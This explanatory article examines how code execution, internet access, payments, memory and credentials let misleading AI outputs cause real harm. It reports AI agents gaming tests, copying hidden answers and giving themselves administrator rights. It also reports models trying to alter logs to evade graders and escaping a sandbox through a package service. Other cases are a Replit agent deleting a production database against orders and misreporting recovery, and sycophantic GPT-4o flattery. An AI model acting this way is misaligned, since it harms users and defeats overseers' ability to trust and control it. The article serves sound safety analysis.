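# How tools and permissions turn misleading AI outputs into real-world actions

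## From a misleading output to an effect in the world

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most people first used these models as chat assistants, which answer a question and leave any action to the person who asked. Developers now also connect the models to tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, describes systems that use a memory, a computer interface and a web browser, and mentions one popular product that makes online purchases.

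Models sometimes produce text that looks like a good result but isn't. When a chat assistant does this, it misleads a reader, but the same text from a system with tools may already have changed a file or spent money. How much damage this does depends partly on the text and partly on what the system can access.

### Passing the test without fixing the bug

Developers cannot read everything a model writes, so they grade it with measures such as automatic tests, user ratings, or scores from another model. A gamed output does well on the measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track.

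Suppose a calendar program gives February 2000 only 28 days because its author forgot that century years divisible by 400 are leap years. A test checks that February 2000 has 29 days, and it fails. A coding model has to fix the bug. It could add the missing rule, or it could add just one line that returns 29 whenever the year is 2000. The test passes either way, but with the one-line patch, February 2400 is still a day short.

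Programmers call this special-casing. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists it among the known ways for a coding model to get credit it hasn't earned, along with altering or deleting the tests and making the program exit early with a success signal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) classifies an edit as a hack if its purpose is to pass the tests by some means other than a correct general solution. In the paper's experiment, some test files expect two different results from the same input. No correct general solution can pass every test in such a file, so a full pass shows that the model used a hack.

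This behavior is usually called reward hacking, which means earning reward or a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, and Gui points out that this includes shortcuts as well as real solutions. Nearly every model in that study tried to recover the answers to hard problems instead of working them out. "Gamed output" is a wider term because it also covers work that a model does for ordinary customers after training.

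An honest mistake is different. The model might misremember the calendar and make every fourth year a leap year. The test would pass again, but the program would wrongly accept 29 February 2100 as a date. This code is a failed attempt to fix the bug, and nothing in it is written just to pass the test. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a paper on confidence and deception in language models, applies the same principle to answers. Its graders don't record a mistake or miscalculation as deception unless they have separate evidence that the model tried to mislead.

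Lying to a person is different from gaming a test. Suppose the model patches the single year to pass the test, records in its working notes that the general rule is still missing, and then tells the user that it has corrected the leap-year rule. That last statement is meant to change what the user believes. *AI Deception* (2025) draws roughly this distinction, treating reward hacking as exploiting a loophole and deception as manipulating beliefs through signals. But it also allows the receiver of the signal to be an evaluation system, so it counts some reward hacks as deception too. That definition is probably too broad for tracing effects, because a test suite that returns the wrong verdict does nothing further by itself, whereas a person who believes the bug is gone will ship the program.

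### What a system can reach

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system's affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that are available to it. Internet access is the standard example. The paper comes from Apollo Research, a London organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, and proposes an approach to auditing that starts from the effects AI systems have on the world and works backwards. Those effects come from a system's behavior, which depends on its capabilities, its propensities (its tendency to do one thing when it could do another) and its affordances. These are shaped by training, computing power and data, which are in turn shaped by the decisions of companies and governments.

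The framework then splits capability three ways:

- An absolute capability is anything the system could do given some hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it can get them.
- A contextual capability is something it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- A reachable capability is something it could do with its present affordances plus any others it could eventually make available from its present position. Every contextual capability is therefore also a reachable one.

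A trained chatbot whose files sit in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, but not the contextual or reachable capability. A model that could browse the web but has no connection lacks the contextual capability to browse. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could, given a browser, find an online calculator. Extra affordances expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute ones. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine any proposal to expand what a system can access, even if the model stays the same.

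The difference between contextual and reachable affordances matters because a list of what a system can do today may be out of date tomorrow without anyone deciding to change it. Affordances also differ in whether the people running the system intended it to have them. They give it granted affordances on purpose, while acquired affordances are ones the system found or obtained for itself, or that somebody left open by mistake. This distinction doesn't line up exactly with the one between contextual and reachable, which depends on when the system can use an affordance. For example, a password forgotten in a readable file is contextual because the system can use it now, but it is acquired because nobody granted it.

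Some access is hard to classify as granted or acquired. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal for talking to researchers, and which manipulates them into connecting it to the internet. The researchers provide the connection, but "acquired" seems the better word because the system manipulated them to get it. A real case from July 2026 is clearer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had granted its models a service for installing software packages, and the models used it to get internet access that nobody had granted, on the way to breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

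Affordances also differ from permissions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, keeps the 2024 definition of affordances and defines permissions as the authorizations a system has to use its capabilities through its affordances. An AI system might have enough technical access to a social media site to read posts but lack permission to publish any, or it might have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. A permission's scope is the set of actions and systems it covers. The playbook recommends asking whether the task needs each affordance, then narrowing the scope of those that remain.

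The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced models, uses the same vocabulary. It lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk, and groups tool access and the level of human oversight with affordances.

### How text becomes action

A language model on its own only returns text, and something else has to act on it. In a chat, a person reads the answer, decides whether to believe it, and then types the command or sends the money.

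In an agent, software acts on the model's output. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses tools, sees the results and continues with limited human involvement. The software around the model, called the harness, is ordinary code with no learning in it. Gui gives the loop as a short algorithm. The harness starts a history with the task and sends it to the model with a list of available tools. If the model's reply includes a tool call, which is text in a set format that software can execute, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history and queries the model again. Otherwise, the harness returns the reply as the final answer and stops.

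With the calendar bug, the model's first tool call might open the file. The harness runs the call and returns the file's contents to the model. The next call edits a line, and another runs the test, which passes. The model then writes that it has fixed the problem, and the loop ends without anyone having had to read the edit.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a model could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. Bolin writes that the agent's output "is not limited to the assistant message", because the tool calls can change files on the user's machine. The message comes last, so a user who relies on it as a check reads it after the edits have been made.

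Many harnesses include an approval step, in which a person or another model must accept a proposed action before the harness executes it. Gui describes harnesses that ask the user before touching files outside the working folder or running a command that is not on an approved list. Many also have a planning mode, in which the agent can inspect a project but not modify it. Switching that mode off changes only the agent's affordances, not the model.

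Another common limit is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. In Codex, Bolin explains, it applies to the built-in tool for running commands, while tools that the user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. In Gui's experiment, models searched the whole file system for leaked answers, but because they ran in a sandbox, they found only the contents of a disposable container. On a programmer's own computer, the same commands would have reached personal files, other projects and credentials.

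### Five affordances

Real agents usually have several affordances at once, which makes it hard to see what each one contributes. Code execution lets the model's text run as a program that can change or delete anything its account has permission to modify. Internet access lets the system read material that strangers wrote and send requests to machines its operators don't own. Payment ability lets it spend someone's money through a stored card or a funded account. Persistent memory is text or data that a system writes in one session and reads in later ones, so a false note can remain after the task that produced it has ended. A standing credential is a key, token or logged-in session that stays valid between tasks, so an agent with one can act in the credential owner's name without asking again.

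### Keeping count

Some simple bookkeeping helps to keep these apart. It is an aid to thinking and not a finding:

effects = N × g × x × (1 − s)

expected loss = effects × L

N is the number of outputs over some period, and g is the share of them that mislead, including gamed outputs and honest mistakes that pass for good work. Of those misleading outputs, x is the share that a person or a program starts to carry out, and s is the share of these that some check stops in time. Those that aren't stopped become consequential actions, which are changes outside the conversation that someone would have to undo, pay for or live with. L is the average loss from each consequential action.

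Take some invented numbers. A chat assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 2% mislead. That makes 20. People act on a tenth of them, so 2, and catch half of those in time, which leaves one effect. Now let an agent make 10,000 tool calls with the same 2%. That makes 200, the harness executes every one it isn't told to hold back, and if checks still catch half, 100 effects remain. The model has become no less honest. To get back to a single effect, the checks would have to stop 199 out of 200. (This overstates the contrast somewhat, since many tool calls only read a file and would harm nobody if they were misguided.)

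Affordances change four of the five terms. The loop raises N. Replacing the human executor with software raises x. It may also lower s, because the person who used to carry out the advice might have noticed that it was wrong. Broad credentials and the ability to make payments raise L.

Tool access could raise or lower g. An agent that can run code can test its own work and catch mistakes that a chat assistant would have passed on, which lowers g. But the same access may also let it edit the test. Similarly, an agent with internet access can check a fact or look up the answer key. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from task to task.

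Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) have already multiplied stages together like this. In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, they model an incident like the one at Hugging Face as a chain of five events: a reward hack, an escape from containment, usable access, persistence and a failure of detection. A simulated run counts as an incident only if all five happen, so a reward hack alone is never a breach. They assumed their input values instead of measuring them, and they say the resulting percentages are good only for comparing sets of controls inside the model.

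Their model also shows where the simple formula can go wrong. The agent's capability feeds into four of the model's five stages, so those four rise together. g and s could easily be linked in a similar way. A model skilled enough to find a subtle shortcut may also produce work that convinces a reviewer, in which case an estimate of s from clumsier models will be too high.

The average loss, L, doesn't show how losses are distributed. An L of ten dollars could mean that every effect costs ten dollars, or that one in 100,000 costs a million and the rest cost nothing. For rare large losses, it matters whether the arrangement is bounded, meaning that it limits the possible harm even if the system's output is misleading. (Stix and colleagues use "Bounded LoC" differently, for a loss of control that does great damage but that people can eventually contain.) A prepaid card with $50 on it bounds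 what an agent can spend, as long as the agent can't reach another means of payment, such as a second card number in somebody's files. An instruction to spend no more than $50 isn't a bound, because it works only when the agent follows it.

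## Chat-only assistants, where a person must act on the answer

In a chat-only product, the model's text goes to a reader, and nothing else happens until the reader acts on it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, note that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code a model wrote, whereas agents can cause harm directly. A chat-only assistant's effects are therefore limited to what its readers are able and willing to do. A student who believes a wrong answer about the law might lose a mark in an exam, while a judge who believes the same answer can sign it into an order.

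### Read, believe, decide, act

Suppose a programmer asks a chat assistant to fix the February 2000 bug, and it proposes the one-line patch. The programmer has to read the patch, believe it works, decide to use it and paste it into the program.

Reading the patch is enough to stop it if the programmer notices the year 2000 written into it. Whether someone believes an answer depends on what they already know and how easily they can check the rest. A programmer who knows the leap-year rule will probably reject the patch, while one who has never heard of it may accept it because the test passes. People often believe an answer but decide not to act on it, because they don't need it or want a second opinion before spending money on it. Acting also takes time and authority, and a colleague may refuse to accept the change.

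In the earlier formula, the first three steps lower x, the share of misleading outputs that someone starts to carry out. Anything that stops an action already under way counts toward s. A person's working speed also limits N. If reading an answer and carrying it out takes five minutes, one person can act on at most 96 answers in an eight-hour day, however fast the model writes.

The need for a person to act on the answer is a real limit, but it applies to each reader separately. If one model serves hundreds of millions of people, they can all get the same kind of bad answer in the same week, and any of them might act on it.

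*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often people act on a chat assistant's answers. The study used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. In 0.018%, users showed signs of having taken actions at odds with their own values. Some had sent messages that the assistant drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

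These rates are low, at roughly one conversation in 2,100 and one in 5,600. But for the paper's hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, they would come to about 48,000 and 18,000 conversations daily. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to say so. These rates aren't estimates of x, because estimating x would require knowing how many of the answers were misleading.

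The potential for distortion also varied by subject. Sharma and colleagues rated it moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software development. They attributed the difference to personal decisions being closely tied to people's values. Ease of checking may also contribute, because a programmer can run the code, but a user who asks what an ex-partner is thinking has little to test the answer against.

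### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of helping them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring answers to appeal to the people judging them, without improving the answers. A sycophantic answer is therefore an output that games a measure, in this case user approval.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those already used in training, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been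 holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, although none of those it used for deployment tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its A/B tests draw partly on the same thumbs ratings that the new reward signal used, so they are poorly suited to catching a model that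 has learned to win users' approval.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. So some users had the update for around five days, including more than three days without any mitigation.

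ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many of them talked to the updated model or what they did afterwards, so the size of the audience is much better established than the harm. The company could replace the model in a day, but that could not undo actions users had already taken, such as sending an angry email.

Approval is a weak measure here, partly because users often give a thumbs-up before they have tried the advice. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more potential for distortion got higher approval than the baseline. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that satisfaction fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on the output in ways they regretted. However, people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations well, so even ratings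 collected later would miss those cases.

### A refund that the chatbot promised

Even a careful reader can have no good reason to doubt the answer. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site said that people who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back at the regular price, applied for the refund within the week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. Staff refused the refund, though one employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

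Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its own rules. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline also hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

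The Air Canada case shows how a false answer takes effect through people, though it isn't evidence about language models in particular, because the airline disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot couldn't issue a refund, and the staff who could refused. Their refusal saved the airline from paying for over a year, but it didn't help Moffatt, who had already paid for the flights. The ruling then made the airline bear the cost. A company that puts a chatbot on its website commits itself in advance, to some extent, to the chatbot's answers.

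### Invented court citations

Lawyers have a duty to check what they rely on. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) treats the case as the best-known example of a mistake that has since become common.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more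 than 800.

The total is still growing, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". That may be right, although the latest figures could rise as he finds more decisions. With a few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It therefore omits the harmless fakes that lawyers caught before filing, as well as undetected ones, which may have done a lot of harm.

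A murder case in Georgia shows how invented citations can end up in a court order when each reader trusts the one before. Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI software to draft the state's briefs opposing the request and the proposed order denying it. The trial court then denied the request in an order that the prosecutor had largely prepared and that cited fake cases, leaving Payne's conviction in place. Land (2026), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, listed nine citations in the order that either didn't exist or didn't support the point. The prosecutor then identified twelve more in the briefs, bringing the total to the 21 unverified citations reported in Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

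The Supreme Court vacated the order, suspended the prosecutor from practicing before it for six months, and barred lawyers on either side from preparing the replacement. The software had no access to the court, so its fake cases could take effect only through a prosecutor who could file documents and a judge who could sign them. Neither stopped the fake cases. In a similar case in Quebec, according to Charlotin's database, a court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

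A false citation can reach a court without changing the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a challenge to a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales. A senior prosecutor's written reasons for continuing a case had referred three times to a judgment that didn't exist. The judges called this unsatisfactory, but they rejected arguments that the principles drawn from the fictitious judgment were wrong in law, so the decision stood. The court didn't establish where the citation came from. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) cites a Guardian report that an AI-generated search summary may have supplied it, in which case the prosecutor need not have used a chatbot.

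Some mistakes are easier for a reader to catch than others. Hicks notes that a free lookup tool will expose a case that doesn't exist, but a reader has to read a real case carefully to find out that it doesn't support the argument. If a draft concedes a point that the client could have won, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Even legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering invented material at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Models have improved since, but the remaining mistakes may be the hardest to check, so the number of bad filings that succeed could rise or fall.

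### When a chatbot is no longer chat-only

The word "chatbot" describes an interface, which may stay the same as the product gains tools. Staufer and colleagues point out that a single chat window can cover everything from answering questions to acting on websites, so users may not anticipate which requests will have real-world effects.

In most cases, an assistant is chat-only if nothing outside the conversation changes before a person acts. Only consequential changes count, because even a web search adds an entry to a server's log.

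- **Built-in search** usually passes. The model retrieves pages and summarizes them, and the reader decides what to do. Staufer and colleagues likewise keep chat products with web search apart from browser agents, which can make transactions. If the same tool can submit a form or place an order, it fails.
- **File access** passes if the model can only read the files. If it can edit or delete them, it fails.
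- **Connectors to mail and calendars** pass when the model reads the inbox and shows a suggested reply in the chat. They fail when it sends the reply or moves a meeting. A product that waits for a click before sending passes for that message, whatever the quality of the click.
- **Text that other software reads automatically** fails if the software acts on it. Suppose a shop asks a model to label each complaint "refund" or "no refund", and a program pays out on every "refund". The model has no tools and has returned only a word, but the money moves before anyone has read it.

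A list of a model's tools isn't enough to show whether a person reads its output. The shop's model doesn't count as an agent in the index because it has neither write access to a computer nor the ability to choose its tools. Yet, as with an agent, no person reads its output. Among the agents that do qualify, Staufer and colleagues found six business products that can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved while the task runs.

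The test works better on a request than on a product, because the same product can be chat-only for one request but not for another. Features that save notes for later conversations need separate treatment, since the saved notes may not matter until weeks later. By this test, Air Canada's chatbot was chat-only, because nothing changed until Moffatt bought a ticket. If the chatbot had been able to pay refunds itself, the same false answer would have cost the airline money before any employee saw it.

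## Code execution

The false answer about refunds cost Air Canada money only after a customer relied on it. But when an agent can execute code, a command takes effect as soon as the harness runs it. If the command names the wrong folder to delete and the account has permission, the computer deletes that folder.

Code execution also lets an agent do more than most other tools do. Suppose a shop gives its agent a tool for looking up orders but none for deleting them. If the agent can also run code, and the order database accepts changes from the agent's account, a one-line program can delete every order. A list of the agent's tools would show only "look up orders" and "run code", so the shop has to check the account's permissions to find out what the agent could do.

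### The coding agent's cycle

A coding agent typically reads and edits files, runs commands, tests the result and reports back, often repeating some of these steps. The harm a misleading output does depends on the step at which it occurs.

Reading changes almost nothing. If the agent misunderstands the calendar program at this point, the mistake stays in its own history. Editing changes a file. Once the agent has added the one-line patch for February 2000, the code contains a bad fix, but only in a copy that nobody is using yet. The programmer can get the old version back from version control, a system that records successive versions of a project. (Git is the most common one.)

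Running a command can have an immediate effect outside the project, such as stopping a service or emptying a database. Even running tests can do this, because tests are programs too. Suppose the calendar's tests create fake bookings and then clear the bookings table. If the settings mistakenly point to the real database, the tests will delete real bookings and may still pass.

The model reports on its work after it has acted. If it has changed nothing and falsely writes that the tests passed, the false report is the only problem, as with a chat assistant. The same claim does more harm after a destructive command, because a user who thinks the work went well won't look for damage.

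Some teams also publish a new version automatically whenever the tests pass. Their customers would get the one-line patch without anyone reading it, much as the shop's payment program acted on the word "refund".

### In a disposable sandbox

This cycle is safest in a disposable container, a sandbox that exists for one run. Gui used containers with no network connection and an account with few privileges, and let the agents read the project but not change it. In a more typical container, where the agent can edit files, a bad command can destroy the agent's own work and perhaps waste the run. Everything outside the container survives if the isolation holds, but isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a shared package service that their per-run containers relied on.

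When a company trains a model in a sandbox, the reward's effect on the model also outlasts the sandbox. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes two examples.

In the first, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could send inputs to the hidden original and check whether its own version produced the same outputs. Instead, it exploited a weakness in the setup to get the original and submitted an exact copy. The copy earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behavior.

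The copy was as good a piece of software as the original, but it was still a gamed output because the task was supposed to exercise the skill of working out a program from its behavior. Comparing outputs can't show whether a program was reconstructed or copied.

In the second example, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site running inside its environment. The instructions required the post's "updated" time to read noon UTC on April 22, 2025, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored the environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, which also earned a positive reward.

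The post matched the instructions, so a grader who looked only at it would have found nothing wrong. The problem was that the AI had acquired administrator rights, which let an account change almost anything on a machine. On a server with real users, taking those rights for a timestamp would have put everyone's data at risk.

OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that unauthorized probing of the environment rose over part of one of them. The vast majority of the cheating was milder than these two examples and usually involved finding answers on public websites or in version history. Probing was most common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says it can't ensure at its scale that every task can be solved as intended. It also notes that developers sometimes want shortcuts,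 which makes it hard to decide what to penalize.

A sandbox can therefore keep the loss from each training episode close to zero while the training rewards increase g, the share of outputs that are misleading, wherever the model is used next.

Code execution can also give a model access to evidence of its own cheating. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to keep an automatic grader from detecting the cheating. It observed attempts to change the record of their tool use, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors read. It also found little sign that the models tried to fool human reviewers.

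### On a developer's own machine

Many programmers run agents on their own computers, often with the same permissions as the programmer. A bad command there can destroy personal documents, other projects and the local copy of a project's version history. Anything stored elsewhere survives, such as code on a remote server or a backup on a disconnected drive. A simple mistake can cause this kind of loss. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that deleted a developer's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup.

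A larger deletion in September 2026 is known from one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the developer said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer was repairing software that analyzes historical stock-options data and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the test copy, the agent treated the pointers as ordinary folders and deleted what they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete.

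The command deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 files a second. At that pace, someone who took ten seconds to notice the problem and stop the command would lose about 4,660 files. To keep the loss below 100, they would have to stop it in about a fifth of a second. Asking for approval first might not have helped much either, since a request to clear out a test folder sounds harmless.

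This looks like an honest mistake rather than a gamed output. The agent reported the damage itself, but only after the files were gone. Its message included the words "I broke something", which Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline.

The agent had also damaged the project's Git repository, which could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the stored copies needed to restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that Reddit users criticized the lack of a remote backup. A copy on another server would probably have limited the loss to changes made since the last upload.

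### Connected to production

Production is the live version of a system, with real customers and data. A bad command there can delete customer records or stop a service that people are using. Backups survive if the agent can't reach them, but data entered since the last backup may be lost. An agent can have access to production because its key grants more permissions than the task requires, or because the product was set up that way.

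In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's AI agent to build an app for SaaStr, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) describes as a community and events business for software entrepreneurs. The agent builds applications from a user's descriptions, a practice known as vibe coding. According to SaaStr's own account, after nine days of work the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

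Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, and had repeated the order many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one. After its database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data. SaaStr hadn't realized that the app used one database for both testing and live use.

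The agent also made up data. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) reports Lemkin's claim that the agent generated more than 4,000 fake users. In Tom's Hardware's account, Lemkin complained about fake data before the deletion on day 9, so at least some of the fabrication seems to have started too early to be a cover-up of the deletion.

The agent then gave Lemkin false information about recovery. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a database rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin later found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes Lemkin recovering the data manually, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup.

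It isn't clear that the agent lied. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have been guessing. The Stack, which was skeptical of Lemkin's account, pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide already said a rollback would reverse database changes. The false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it and given up, he would have lost the data permanently.

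Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones and announced a planning-only mode. SaaStr thought that the separation would have prevented the deletion but that the planning mode wouldn't truly enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but not the production database. People with permission to edit the production database can restore it separately.

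### Failures after the merge

People tend to notice a missing database quickly. Code that games a test can sit in a program for months without causing trouble.

Suppose the programmer accepts the one-line patch and merges it into the team's shared version. The program now handles February 2000 correctly, and the tests pass. A year later, a museum starts using the program to catalog old letters, including one dated 29 February 1600. That date is valid because 1600, like 2000, is divisible by 400, but the program rejects it because the patch covers only 2000. By then, other code may depend on the faulty function. The team can still find the old version in Git, but restoring all of it would also remove a year of later work.

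*SpecBench* (2026) comes fairly close to measuring this problem. It gives coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from parsers for a common data format to operating system kernels. Each task has two sets of tests. The agent's target is its score on the first set, and the second, held-out set checks whether features work together in realistic use. The reward hacking gap is the first score minus the second. A hypothetical agent that passes 98% of the first set and 70% of the second has a gap of 28 percentage points.

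Pass rates on the first set were uniform across tasks, but the gap grew with task complexity. Larger projects therefore seem to make it easier for an agent to pass the tests without producing working software.

The name "reward hacking gap" is probably too strong. An agent that overlooked how two features interact would also do worse on the held-out tests, so the gap includes ordinary mistakes as well as gaming. The distinction may not matter to someone who later depends on the code. *SpecBench* also finds these failures in an experiment and doesn't follow merged code in use, so it can't show how often companies run into them or what they cost.

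### How often coding agents game their tests

Findings about gaming depend on the model, the difficulty of the task and the definition of gaming. Gui gave eight models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects and ran each model three times per task. Gui used Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline and left out OpenAI's GPT models because they didn't work with the harness. Gui had removed the answers from the environment, so the experiment measured only attempts to find them.

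On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models made such an attempt. The other two tasks were among the easier ones. Claude's only recorded search was on a build-failure task, where Gui considers looking through installed packages ordinary engineering. The results combine each model's three runs on a task, so they don't give a rate per run. A failed search for the answer didn't always lead to bad code. In one case Gui describes, a model tried several ways to get the official fix, found nothing and then worked out a fix by analyzing the code.

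As *Truthgate* (2026) explains, ImpossibleBench alters tasks from two standard coding benchmarks so that models can pass only by cheating. Frontier models often passed, especially on tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects. Some changed the tests, while others added special cases to their code to pass them. *Truthgate* points out that SWE-bench and similar benchmarks run the tests on the project as the agent leaves it, which is a weakness because a cheating agent controls what is in that project.

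Impossible tasks are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often agents cheat on normal work. *EvilGenie* (2025) used problems that agents could solve and found reward hacking by all three commercial coding agents it tested, even on unambiguous problems. The agents wrote the expected answers directly into their code in 0% to 2.1% of cases on one set of problems and in 22.2% to 44.4% on another.

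*EvilGenie* also found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less often. This could mean that newer models are more honest, or that the hacking had moved to harder tasks, which the paper couldn't rule out. Gui's results fit the second explanation, since more models tended to attempt hacks on harder tasks. A falling hacking rate on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence that agents hack less in actual use, because people give more capable agents harder work.

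Removing opportunities to cheat lowers inflated scores. Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, a coding software company, which found that one frontier model had found the existing fix in most of the tasks it appeared to solve. Its score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the web and the project's version history. Other work Gui cites found that models still looked for shortcuts after their network access was cut off, but did so less often when the prompt named the forbidden sources.

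### Whether ordinary engineering practice is enough

Programmers developed ways to limit the damage from their mistakes long before they had agents. A colleague reviews each change, version control keeps the old code, and a staging system, a realistic copy of production, lets the team try a new version before customers see it. The incidents above arguably happened because people neglected these practices. SaaStr's app had no separate test database, and the developer who lost 48,000 files apparently had no remote copy.

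This is largely right about sudden deletions. Separate databases would have kept Replit's agent away from the live records, and a remote copy would have preserved most of the lost project. These protections work even if the agent is wrong or dishonest, as long as it can't change them. If a company backs up a database every hour to a place the agent can't access, a bad command can destroy at most about an hour of new data, although the company may still have to shut down its service while it restores the backup. Git on the developer's own machine didn't limit the loss in this way, because the agent could delete the history along with the files.

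The argument is weaker for code that games its automated tests, because passing them doesn't show that the code works. Staging catches a fault only if something there triggers it, and nobody testing the calendar program would think to enter a date in 1600. Review can still catch the fault, but only if someone has time to read the change carefully.

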